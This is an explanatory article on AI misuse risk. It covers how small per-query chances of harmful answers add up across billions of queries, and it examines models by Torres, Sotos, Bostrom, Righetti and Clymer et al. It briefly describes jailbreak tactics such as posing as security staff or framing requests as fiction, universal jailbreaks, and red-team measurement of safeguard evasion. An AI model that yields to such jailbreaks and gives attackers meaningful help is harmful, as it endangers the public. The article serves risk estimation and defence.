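# How small chances of AI misuse add up across many users and repeated attempts

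## How small chances add up

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to do harm, such as defrauding people or breaking into a computer network. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for such help, and the models mostly do. But a language model builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates, so it can refuse a request one time and answer it fully the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) got harmful answers from models by repeating questions that those models nearly always refused. This is why people speak of a model's chance of giving harmful help, which may be tiny for a well-guarded model.

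Suppose each question sent to a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. A person who asks one forbidden question will almost certainly not get a harmful answer. But people send the leading models billions of questions a day, and a billion questions would produce, on average, a thousand harmful answers. It is hard to know whether to call such a model safe, since that also depends on who is asking and what they can do with an answer.

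### The scale of use

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI's Adam Fry said the service had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion in two months (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Google's rival app, Gemini, has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Many people presumably use both, so the two apps together have fewer than 2.2 billion users.

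The available message counts are older than the current count of 1.2 billion users. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* put ChatGPT at 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, up from about one billion the previous December. Search Engine Journal gives a consistent figure of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user per week. If today's users write at the same rate, they send about 31 billion messages a week, or 4.4 billion a day. This extrapolation may well be low, because people use ChatGPT more often over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). It also excludes other companies' models.

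### Queries, tries and actors

Arguments about misuse often go wrong because people are unclear about what they are counting, so the terms need to be defined before any calculation. In a hypothetical case, two people want to lock up a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. They can program a little, but not well enough to do this alone, so they ask an AI model for help.

Each message they send, together with the answer it gets, is a *query*. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) explains that OpenAI likewise counts each prompt as one "message" in its usage data. A *conversation* is a run of queries in which the model can see what came before. An *account* is a login with one provider, and the pair may hold five of them, under different names and at different companies. The two are still one *actor*, a person or group with a purpose, however many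 conversations, accounts and models they use. Providers see accounts but cannot directly see actors, so the pair may look like five unrelated customers.

A *try* is a query or conversation in which an actor seeks harmful help, such as a request for a program that will encrypt the hospital's files. The actor's harmless requests, such as for a lunch recipe or help with an ordinary bug, are not tries. The whole effort, from the first question to the ransom note, is one *misuse attempt*, and it may contain hundreds of tries.

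The developer has *safeguards* against them, meaning everything it does to stop misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering queries and answers, monitoring use, banning accounts and checking identities. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should stop. To jailbreak the model, our pair might pose as the hospital's own security staff or hide the request inside fiction.

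Suppose a jailbreak works and the model answers. It may explain what ransomware is, which breaks the developer's rules but doesn't help the attackers. Or it may fix the faulty program they had been struggling with. Only the fix is *meaningful assistance*, help that raises an actor's chance of causing serious harm. The size of that increase is the *uplift*. Even with a working program, the attackers still have to get into the hospital's network, and the hospital may have good backups. A harmful answer, meaningful assistance and actual harm are therefore separate events, each with its own probability. Researchers most often measure harmful answers because they can test for them in a laboratory without waiting for a real attack.

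### The expected count

Write N for the number of queries and p for the chance that any one of them gets a harmful answer. The *expected count* is the average number of harmful answers, the figure one would arrive at by running the same day over and over and averaging the daily totals. To find it, add up the separate chances:

expected count = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

If each of N queries has the same chance p of misuse, the expected number of misuses is Np. With 4.4 billion queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance for each, that is 4,400 a day.

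The average number of harmful answers equals the sum of each query's chance of producing one, whether or not the queries are independent. For example, a provider might handle a million queries a day through a single filter that fails on one day in a million. On that day every query gets a harmful answer, and on all other days none does. Each query still has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, so the average is still one a day, but they come a million at a time, on days that are on average a few thousand years apart.

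Plainly an average of one is a poor description of life under such a filter. For that one needs a different quantity.

### The chance of at least one

The *chance of at least one* is the probability that one or more harmful answers occur. The easiest way to find it is to work out the chance that none occurs and subtract from 1. A single query passes harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells nothing about the outcome of another once their separate chances are known, then the chance that two in a row pass harmlessly is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all N do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. So:

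chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718…, so the chance of at least one occurrence is close to 1 − e^(−Np). This approximation depends only on the product of N and p, so a million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each give practically the same result as a thousand queries with a one-in-a-thousand chance each.

A request for a recipe and a request for ransomware have very different chances of producing a harmful result, so real queries do not share one p. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the general formula. They multiply the separate chances of a harmless result, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), and subtract the product from 1 to get what they call the aggregate risk. When every chance is small, this is about 1 − e^(−expected count), so the shortcut still works.

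Multiplying the probabilities requires the failures to be independent. For the filter that breaks one day in a million, the formula would give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer on a given day, when the true chance is one in a million. The formula can also underestimate the chance. If a fault strikes exactly one query every day, the expected count is again one, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 100%. An expected count of one is therefore compatible with almost any chance of at least one harmful answer, depending on how the failures are correlated. Among real users, a shared jailbreak can correlate a great many failures.

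The chance of at least one harmful answer in a day cannot exceed the expected number of harmful answers that day, whether or not the answers are independent. Every day with a harmful answer adds at least one to the total, so the share of such days cannot be larger than the average number of harmful answers per day. Similarly, if the expected number of catastrophes of some kind is 0.001 a year, the chance of at least one in a year is at most one in a thousand.

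### A million queries at one in a million

In a footnote, Angell and colleagues suppose that a model receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They conclude that the model would on average produce at least one harmful output a day, which is correct as a statement about the average. But their formula is 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε = 1, where ε is the chance per query and n is the number of queries. The left-hand side is the chance of at least one harmful output that day, while nε is the expected number of harmful outputs. If the chance per query is exactly one in a million, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one is 0.632.

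The two are close when nε is small, and that is where the approximation comes from. They part company as nε approaches 1:

| Expected count (Np) | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

At an expected count of one a day, about 37% of days have no harmful output, 37% have exactly one, 18% have two, and 8% have three or more. Over a year, that is roughly 134 days with none and an average total of 365 harmful outputs. The slip doesn't affect the paper's method, which estimates the chance for single queries. It would also hardly matter to the paper's point at billions of queries a day, because with thousands of expected failures, at least one is almost certain if they are independent.

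The choice between the expected count and the chance of at least one matters when deciding what to worry about. Suppose a developer improves its safeguards tenfold and cuts the expected count of some harm from 100 a year to 10. The chance of at least one barely changes, from practically 100% to 99.995%. By that measure the improvement achieved almost nothing, although 90 fewer harms occur each year. The expected count is the better guide for fraud, where each case does limited damage and the damage accumulates. When a single instance would be a disaster, the chance of at least one is the natural measure. Jones and colleagues have such cases in mind when they define their problem as whether *any* query in a deployment will produce the behaviour.

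### Matching N to p

Both formulas work only if N counts the same kind of event that p describes. Safety tests usually consist of harmful requests, so their failure rate is the chance that a single harmful request succeeds. The 4.4 billion daily messages are overwhelmingly ordinary queries, so multiplying that number by the failure rate wrongly counts ordinary queries as attempts at misuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. Then 4.4 billion daily queries contain 440,000 attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.44 a day, and the chance of at least one that day is about 36% if the attempts are independent. The earlier figure of 4,400 a day was ten thousand times higher because it applied the one-in-a-million chance to each query rather than to each attempt.

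Another way to estimate the risk is to count actors. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is seriously planning something like the attack on the hospital, and that each of those 1,200 actors has a 1% chance of getting meaningful assistance over the whole attempt, including retries. The expected number who get it is 12, and if their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. If instead one user in a hundred million has such plans, there are 12 actors, the expected number falls to 0.12, and the chance of at least one falls to 11%. These inputs are again made up, but they show that the result depends heavily on how many people have serious intent, and we can learn very little about that from the number of users.

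Counting by actor is useful because it groups repeated attempts together. An actor who fails ten times and succeeds on the eleventh try has got what they wanted, but the chance of success per query doesn't reflect that the same actor made all eleven tries.

### What a clean test proves

So far p has been a given. In practice somebody has to measure it, usually by sending the model a set of test queries and counting the failures. With a good model the count is often zero, but that doesn't mean the failure rate is zero.

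The formula for the chance of at least one, turned round, shows how much a clean result is worth. If the true failure rate is p and the n tests are independent, all of them come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). Now ask how large p could be before a clean result became surprising, taking "surprising" to mean a less than one-in-twenty event. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, and so:

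95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar queries could produce up to 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests in a row without a failure. Even if the true rate were one in a million, ChatGPT's estimated traffic would still produce 4,400 failures a day.

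According to Jones and colleagues, a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployment involves billions a day. Angell and colleagues use a set of 313 harmful questions. If a model were asked each question once and refused them all, the test would show a failure rate below about 1% on similar questions.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 1,000 clean tests, the true rate may be 0.2% or one in a billion, and the tests do little to distinguish between them. A model that fails once in a million queries passes 1,000 tests without a failure 99.9% of the time. A best guess therefore requires some prior assumption about the failure rate. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession puts the chance of failure on the next query at 1 in n + 2 after n clean tests. Here that is 1 in 1,002, or about 1,000 failures in a million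 queries. But the rule assumes that every failure rate from zero to 100% was equally likely before the test, which is unrealistic for a model trained to refuse.

The rule of three applies only to queries from the same pool as the test queries. If the testers wrote plain requests and the attackers use jailbreaks, 1,000 tests without a failure put no upper limit on the attackers' chance of success, and adding more plain requests would not change that. Jones and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason tests miss failures, separate from the difference in the number of queries.

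### Where opinions divide

Everyone in the debate accepts the formulas, but they disagree about what to put into them. Some argue that the number of users is decisive, because among a billion people even a very rare kind of misuse is nearly certain to happen somewhere. Others think the danger comes from a small number of determined actors, who retry, change accounts and swap jailbreaks until something works, and whose chances bear little relation to the average user's. Sceptics argue that these calculations overstate the danger, because most harmful answers give no meaningful help and most people who receive such help never manage to do serious harm.

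## The view that enough users make rare misuse almost certain

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put new kinds of abuse "widely within reach of individuals or small groups". Nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large organisations, so very few people could have used them even if they had wanted to. Several writers later developed Joy's warning into a mathematical argument that if enough people can cause a catastrophe, someone will, however unlikely any one of them is to do it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, returned to the warning in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

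This reasoning can look strong when applied to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that every user has the same tiny chance of causing a catastrophe with the model's help in the coming year, and that users act independently. If that chance is one in 400 million, the expected number of catastrophes is three, and the chance of at least one is 95%. The chance per user would have to be below one in 23 billion to bring the chance of at least one catastrophe below 5%. Both chances seem like zero for a single person. No developer could tell them apart by testing, because under the rule of three, supporting the lower one would take about 70 billion trials without a catastrophe.

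### Five hundred doomsday buttons

In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) imagines a planet of ten billion people, 500 of whom have a "doomsday button" that causes total destruction. Each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. Torres concludes that civilisation would have a 99% chance per decade of collapsing.

The calculation is correct. Each holder has a 0.99 probability of getting through the decade without a slip, so the probability that all 500 do is 0.99^500, or 0.0066. The chance of at least one press is then 99.3%. If slips are equally likely at any time, the chance of disaster reaches 50% after about 17 months.

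The result depends only on the number of buttons and the chance that each is pressed, so the ten billion bystanders have no effect on it. With 50 buttons, the chance of at least one press falls to 39%, and with five it falls to 5%. The expected count, which is five presses in Torres's case, is of little use here because nobody would be left after the first press.

The people in Torres's example press their buttons by accident, whereas misuse is deliberate. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres argues that far more people might end civilisation by mistake than on purpose. Anyone who set out to cause human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. That rules out most states and most terrorists, because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. The remaining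 candidates are apocalyptic believers, some ecoterrorists and the kind of person who commits a school massacre. A 1% chance per decade may be reasonable for an accidental press by someone who lives with a button for years. The same arithmetic applies to misuse, but 1% would be absurdly high as the chance that an ordinary person would press the button on purpose.

Torres also compares a world of pacifists who have many such weapons with a world of psychopaths who have only one. The pacifists' world is safer, so the number of people with access is a poor guide to the risk unless we also know who they are.

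### How long a civilisation would last

The physician John Sotos, a retired US Air Force colonel, added time to the sum in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). His model has two parameters. E is the number of entities, meaning people or groups, that are able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If the entities act independently, the same multiplication as for queries gives the chance that none of them does so in y years:

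survival = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the point at which this falls to one half. Solving for y, with ln for the natural logarithm, gives

median survival = ln 0.5 ÷ (E × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 ÷ (E × P)

As with queries, the result depends only on a product, here the number of capable people times each one's yearly chance of misuse. Increasing either one tenfold shortens the median time to the first misuse by the same factor.

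In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) calculated how long civilisation would survive if P were one in a million a year. Median survival would be 231 years with 3,000 capable molecular biologists and 23 years with 30,000. His largest E, the roughly 180,000 people who have published on genetic techniques, gives a median of less than four years. The table adds two smaller values of P for comparison.

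| People able to end civilisation (E) | Yearly chance for each (P) | Chance of collapse within a year | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 231 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3% | 23 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 1 million | 16% | 3.9 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.2% | 385 years |

In the 2019 paper, Sotos forecasts a median survival time for humanity of decades to centuries. With 180,000 capable people, that corresponds to a P of roughly one in ten million to one in a hundred million.

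E is hard to estimate because authorship is a loose proxy for ability. A paper on a genetic technique may list a statistician, a clinician who supplied samples and a laboratory head who has not done bench work in years. Technicians, students and company scientists may be highly skilled but publish nothing. Even an expert in gene editing may not know how to make a pathogen that spreads around the world. Sotos recognises this problem and in 2021 counted only molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation, but nobody has a list of them.

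P combines the probabilities of a chain of events into one number. Somebody has to want to cause harm on this scale, choose a pathogen as the means, make it, avoid arrest and release it, and the outbreak then has to be bad enough to bring civilisation down. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates agents who want to kill a large part of humanity from those who want to destroy civilisation, set off a global war or cause extinction, and P has to cover them all. Sotos uses one in a million as an example and thinks it is probably too low, but he has no past cases from which to estimate P.

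The years since 2019 provide a weak check. If each of 180,000 people had had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation every year, it would have had only about a 28% chance of surviving until now. At one in ten million, it would have had an 88% chance. Its survival therefore favours the lower figure by about three to one.

Sotos built the model to address the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when they could have arisen in so many places. Under his formula, half of all civilisations are gone after one median lifetime, three quarters after two, and all but about one in 10^24 after 80. The mathematician Joshua Cooper had already proposed the same answer to the paradox in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that any species that reaches space will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry,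 and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

Sotos quotes a lifespan of 8,000 years in connection with Cooper's argument, but this doesn't fit the inputs he restates, which imply about a thousand releases a year. At that rate the first release would come after about nine hours on average, and in Cooper's argument a single release destroys a civilisation. A lifespan of 8,000 years would fit that rate only if about one release in eight million were fatal. Cooper's qualitative argument doesn't depend on the figure, which is best not used.

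### The few who would do it

Sotos assumes that each capable person has some chance of acting, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to believe this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, though no single bomb could end civilisation. Their motives might be ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He gives the name "apocalyptic residual" to the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and could not be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

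According to Bostrom, it almost follows from the law of large numbers that rare misuse becomes almost certain with enough users. Under this law, the share of people who do something in a large enough group of independent people will be close to the average chance of doing it. If that chance is one in a million, eight billion people will contain close to 8,000 who would act. But the law doesn't provide the average chance, and Bostrom's list of motives only makes it likely that the chance is above zero, which is no reason to expect 8,000 such people instead of eight.

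How much that gap matters depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two technologies, each of which would let a semi-skilled team of five make a weapon in a year. If the weapon is one bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If it is a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. Eight willing people with the means to make the germ would be about as bad as 8,000, whereas 8,000 attackers with weapons that destroy one city each would do far more damage than eight.

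Bostrom uses the same uncertainty to argue that making people less violent would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing people a future weapon would require to devastate civilisation, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the old number of willing people and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range spanning three orders and 5% of a range spanning six.

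Similarly, halving the number of Torres's buttons from 500 to 250 lowers the chance of disaster per decade only from 99% to 92%. But when the expected number of disasters is far below one, halving the number of dangerous people halves the risk. The argument therefore supports drastic remedies only where disaster is already close to certain. Bostrom considers one such remedy, surveillance thorough enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

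He leaves open whether a technology this dangerous will ever appear, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none will. In a later essay with Matthew van der Merwe, quoted by Mind Matters (2021), he writes that if a weapon of mass destruction ever becomes easy enough to use, the ruin of civilisation is "virtually certain".

### What AI changes

AI fits this argument because a capable model can increase the number of people able to do harm without changing what anyone wants. Sotos made this connection in 2021, and he worried less about superintelligence (a machine far better than people at nearly everything) than about "savant" software, which far outperforms people in one or a few fields. His model counts a superintelligence as one more entity. If it had the same P as everyone else, adding it to 3,000 capable biologists would shorten the median survival by 28 days.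 Software that raised the number of capable people from 3,000 to 30,000 would shorten it by 208 years.

Amodei also thinks that ability and murderous intent may well be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a great deal to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin gas in 1995, failed to produce anthrax or Ebola weapons although it had a member trained in virology. Amodei fears that a model could coach an unskilled person through the work over weeks or months. By Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, its models may already have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He believed the models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, someone with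 a science or engineering degree outside biology could complete the whole process.

Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection, that people able to carry out such an attack may not want to. The germ might infect the attacker, it would be hard to target particular victims with it, and the months of careful work would defeat most disturbed people. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks relying on motives to stay as they are is flimsy protection, since the wish to kill as many people as possible has to arise only once. He thinks the risk of a major attack is serious when "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". This is a much weaker claim than virtual certainty, and he doesn't estimate the probability.

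In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025), a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, estimated the yearly chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. Instead of a single P, the calculation uses separate factors for how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make the virus, what share would get past the authorities, what share would try in a given year, and how often a release would grow into an epidemic. Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise viruses as complex as influenza, that it also helps to plan the attack, and that nobody adds new protections. The first two rows below are Righetti's, and the others are calculated from them.

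| | Before | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Chance over ten years, if nothing changes | 1.5% | 10% |
| Yearly chance per capable person | about 1 in 59 million | about 1 in 93 million |

The sevenfold rise in risk is serious, and Righetti estimates that it would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. But an epidemic would still be far from "almost certain" within any period that a government plans for. At 1.05% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic would take about 280 years to reach 95%. The chance per capable person is also dozens of times lower than Sotos's one in a million, and the event is smaller, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths instead of the end of civilisation.

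Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI help is very wide, from 0.15% to 12.75%, or 1.5% to 74% over a decade. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) reviewed the estimates and gave somewhat lower ones. Their median estimate was that AI help raises the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only sevenfold because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable are less likely to try. About 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would attempt to make a virus in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million people with other science degrees, which AI doubles to 0.06. Amodei takes the opposite view, that experts are unlikely to kill and the danger comes from people with less expertise.

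The two do not measure quite the same thing. Righetti's rate is for trying to make a virus, and a violent person without training may never consider that method. AI could change this by more than a factor of two. If all 981,000 capable people were as likely to try as the biologists, Righetti's other inputs would give a risk of about 6% a year, or 45% over a decade. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether people who gain the ability also start to think of using it, which laboratory tests of a model cannot measure.

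### Three premises

The argument from numbers has three premises: many people gain the means to cause great harm, each has some chance of using those means, and those chances are independent of one another. A person can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

AI most directly affects the means, but using a chatbot is far from enough to provide them. Righetti's figure of 981,000 people who could engineer a virus with AI help is less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users. For a simpler crime, such as sending fraudulent messages, the share would be far larger. The E in Sotos's formula therefore differs for each kind of harm, and it can grow quickly if models improve, even when the number of users stays the same.

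Disaster also doesn't become almost certain just because each person has *some* chance of attacking. Suppose AI reached the most dangerous person first, and each person after that were half as likely to attack as the one before. The expected number of attackers would never exceed twice the first person's chance, however many users followed, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Real populations aren't arranged this neatly, but the example shows that adding users makes disaster almost certain only if the new users keep adding enough risk. Bostrom's figure of one in a million meets that condition for humanity as a whole. The figure may not hold for the next hundred million people who sign up for a chatbot, since many of them want help with homework.

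Torres's 99% assumes that the 500 button holders make mistakes independently, each with a 1% chance. But Torres also points out that instrument failures and misread data have brought the world close to nuclear war, and a faulty instrument can mislead many people at once. If the 1% were instead the chance that a single warning system failed and led all 500 to press their buttons, the chance of disaster would also be 1%. Similarly, bad days are rare when a filter fails for every query at once.

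## The view that the danger lies in a few determined people

If a hundred million people use a model, and each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of causing some serious harm with it in a given year, the expected number of harms is one. If the users act independently, the chance of at least one harm is 63%. If instead ten of those users are determined to cause the harm and have a 10% chance each, while everyone else has no chance, the expected number is still one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

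The average chance per user is also the same, so a developer who knew only the average could not tell the two populations apart. As the table shows, the two populations require very different responses.

| | Risk spread evenly over 100 million users | Risk concentrated in ten of them |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 65% |
| Expected number after banning the ten most dangerous users | 0.9999999 | 0 |
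| Expected number after another 100 million typical users join | 2 | 1 |

People who think the danger lies in a few determined actors believe the right-hand column is much closer to reality. Only records of real offenders could confirm this. If they are right, N should be the number of people who seriously try, and p should be the chance that a given one of them succeeds with the effort they are willing to make.

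### When new users add risk

If the danger comes from ten people, adding users raises the risk when some of the new users also have serious intent. Ten more such people, each with a 10% chance of causing harm, would raise the expected number of harms to two and the chance of at least one to 88%.

Whether growth brings in more people determined to cause harm depends partly on why they hadn't signed up before. Somebody planning an attack has a reason to look for useful tools early, and almost anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot. The first hundred million users may therefore include more of these people than the next hundred million. But this is a guess about motives, and it could be wrong if a service opens in a new country or if somebody forms the intention only after using the model for a while.

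Harmless newcomers can also add risk indirectly. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) that people who are not misusing a model may find and share jailbreaks, possibly including universal ones that work on nearly any harmful request. If a shared jailbreak raised each of the ten people's chances of causing harm from 10% to 30%, the expected number of harms would rise from one to three, even though nobody dangerous had joined.

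Banning the right ten people is harder than it looks from the table. Suppose a monitoring system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would flag about a million accounts, of which nine would belong to dangerous people. A developer could not ban them all without seriously harming innocent customers, and checking them by hand would take a very large number of reviewers. The developer can, however, make harmful help slow and tiresome to get, which burdens the ten without anyone having to identify them.

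### An attacker's time as the measure

The delay needed depends on how long attackers will persist. Clymer and colleagues modeled this for a hypothetical developer who wants to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below some limit. The model covers novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice's effort counts as a misuse attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks and aims at large-scale harm, so idle questions are excluded. The formula does not include the number of users.

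The inputs are:

- *a*, the expected number of misuse attempts in a year
- *D*, the expected damage from each attempt that succeeds
- *f(t)*, the distribution of time that actors are willing to invest
- *p(t)*, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the actor invests time *t*
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests per day that an actor would make of a model without safeguards
- *E(r)*, the total time an actor loses to evading safeguards in getting *r* requests answered.

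There are three versions of the success curve: *p_none* for a world without the AI model, *p_pre* for a model without safeguards, and *p_post* for the model with its safeguards on. Each gives a level of risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is an average. It takes the chance of success for each length of time and weights it by the share of actors who will invest that long. Multiplying by *a* gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying by *D* turns successes into damage. The uplift from the safeguarded model is then the difference it makes:

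uplift = R_post − R_none

Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time people will invest and the chance of success without AI. Tests of the unprotected model help them to estimate *p_pre* and *Q*. That leaves *p_post*, which comes from the curve for the unprotected model with the lost time added:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an actor needs r/Q days to make *r* requests and act on the answers. Safeguards add E(r) days, for a total of r/Q + E(r), but don't change the chance of success once the actor has made the same progress. On this account, safeguards prevent attacks only by making them take longer, which leads some people to give up.

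The paper's printed formula for the risk without AI mistakenly uses *p_pre*, the curve for the model without safeguards, instead of *p_none*, which the definitions require. The paper assumes that safeguards can only slow an actor down, so *p_post* is never higher than *p_pre*. Anyone who used the formula as printed would therefore conclude that no safeguarded model ever adds risk.

To find E(r), the developer pays a group of testers, called a red team, to try to get round the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests covering the stages of an attack, and the testers may try them in any order and wording. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The developer then plots requests answered against time spent for each tester. Testers who would have been banned keep their accounts, and the developer adds to their time the delay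 that a ban would have caused. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to get past the identity checks. The testers should be more skilled than the average novice, so that the results are more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

### A small worked case

In an invented example, 100 novices try to cause a particular harm each year, and each success does $100 million in damage. Sixty give up after a month, thirty after three months and ten after a year. They must spend two months evading the safeguards for every month's worth of answers. A year of effort therefore achieves as much as four months with an unprotected model, three months as much as one month, and one month as much as ten days. The chances of success below are also invented.

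| Time invested | Actors | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 2% | 20% | 7% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.23** | **4.1** | **1.0** |
| **Chance of at least one, if independent** | | **21%** | **99%** | **64%** |

With safeguards, the thirty actors who invest three months produce 0.3 expected successes and the ten who invest a year produce 0.7. The uplift is 1.0 − 0.23, or 0.77 successes, which is $77 million of damage a year. Without safeguards, the uplift would be 3.87 successes, or $387 million, so the safeguards remove four fifths of it.

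The ten most persistent people account for about half of the expected successes with the unprotected model and 70% with the protected one. Delay stops the least patient people first, so more of the remaining risk comes from those willing to put up with it. Sixty more people willing to spend a month would add nothing to the risk from the protected model, while ten more willing to spend a year would add 0.7 expected successes. A developer therefore needs to know how many people would persist for a year, and total traffic is almost useless for estimating that number.

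The formula gives an odd result when safeguards are very strong. An actor who loses all their time to evasion makes no progress, so *p_post* falls to zero, below the 2% the same person would have had without AI. This would imply that access to AI protects the public by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers might waste a year this way, but most would presumably notice they were making no progress and go back to books and search engines. Using the higher of *p_post* and *p_none* would be more cautious.

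### What happens when the safeguards fail

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure of all the safeguards. Novices start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment somebody releases a universal jailbreak, after which the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. Those partway through an attempt keep their progress and work faster from then on. In the worked example, somebody nine months into a year-long attempt has done three months' worth of work. With the jailbreak, they do another three months' worth in the remaining three months, so they finish with six months' worth instead of four.

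In the simulation, risk had levelled off before the jailbreak appeared. It then rose quickly, crossed the developer's limit three months later, and levelled off again at a higher level. In the worked case, expected successes would correspondingly rise from 1.0 to 4.1 a year.

The three months come from example parameters that the researchers chose to illustrate the method, so they are not a forecast for any real model. A delay is plausible because people need time to turn answers into an attack. It gives the developer a chance to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer's response takes a month, a figure they call arbitrary. That is soon enough in their simulation, but they say it would be too slow if a universal jailbreak allowed somebody to cause large-scale harm within days.

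They also assume that the jailbreak does not change how often people start new attempts. That seems optimistic for a jailbreak that spreads on social media, since news that the safeguards have failed could tempt people who had thought an attack was beyond them. More attempts would push the risk past the limit sooner.

### Six assumptions

The uplift model rests on six assumptions:

1. Novices succeed only if they invest at least two weeks.
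2. A fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would of an unprotected model, and simply spend more time evading safeguards.
6. Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

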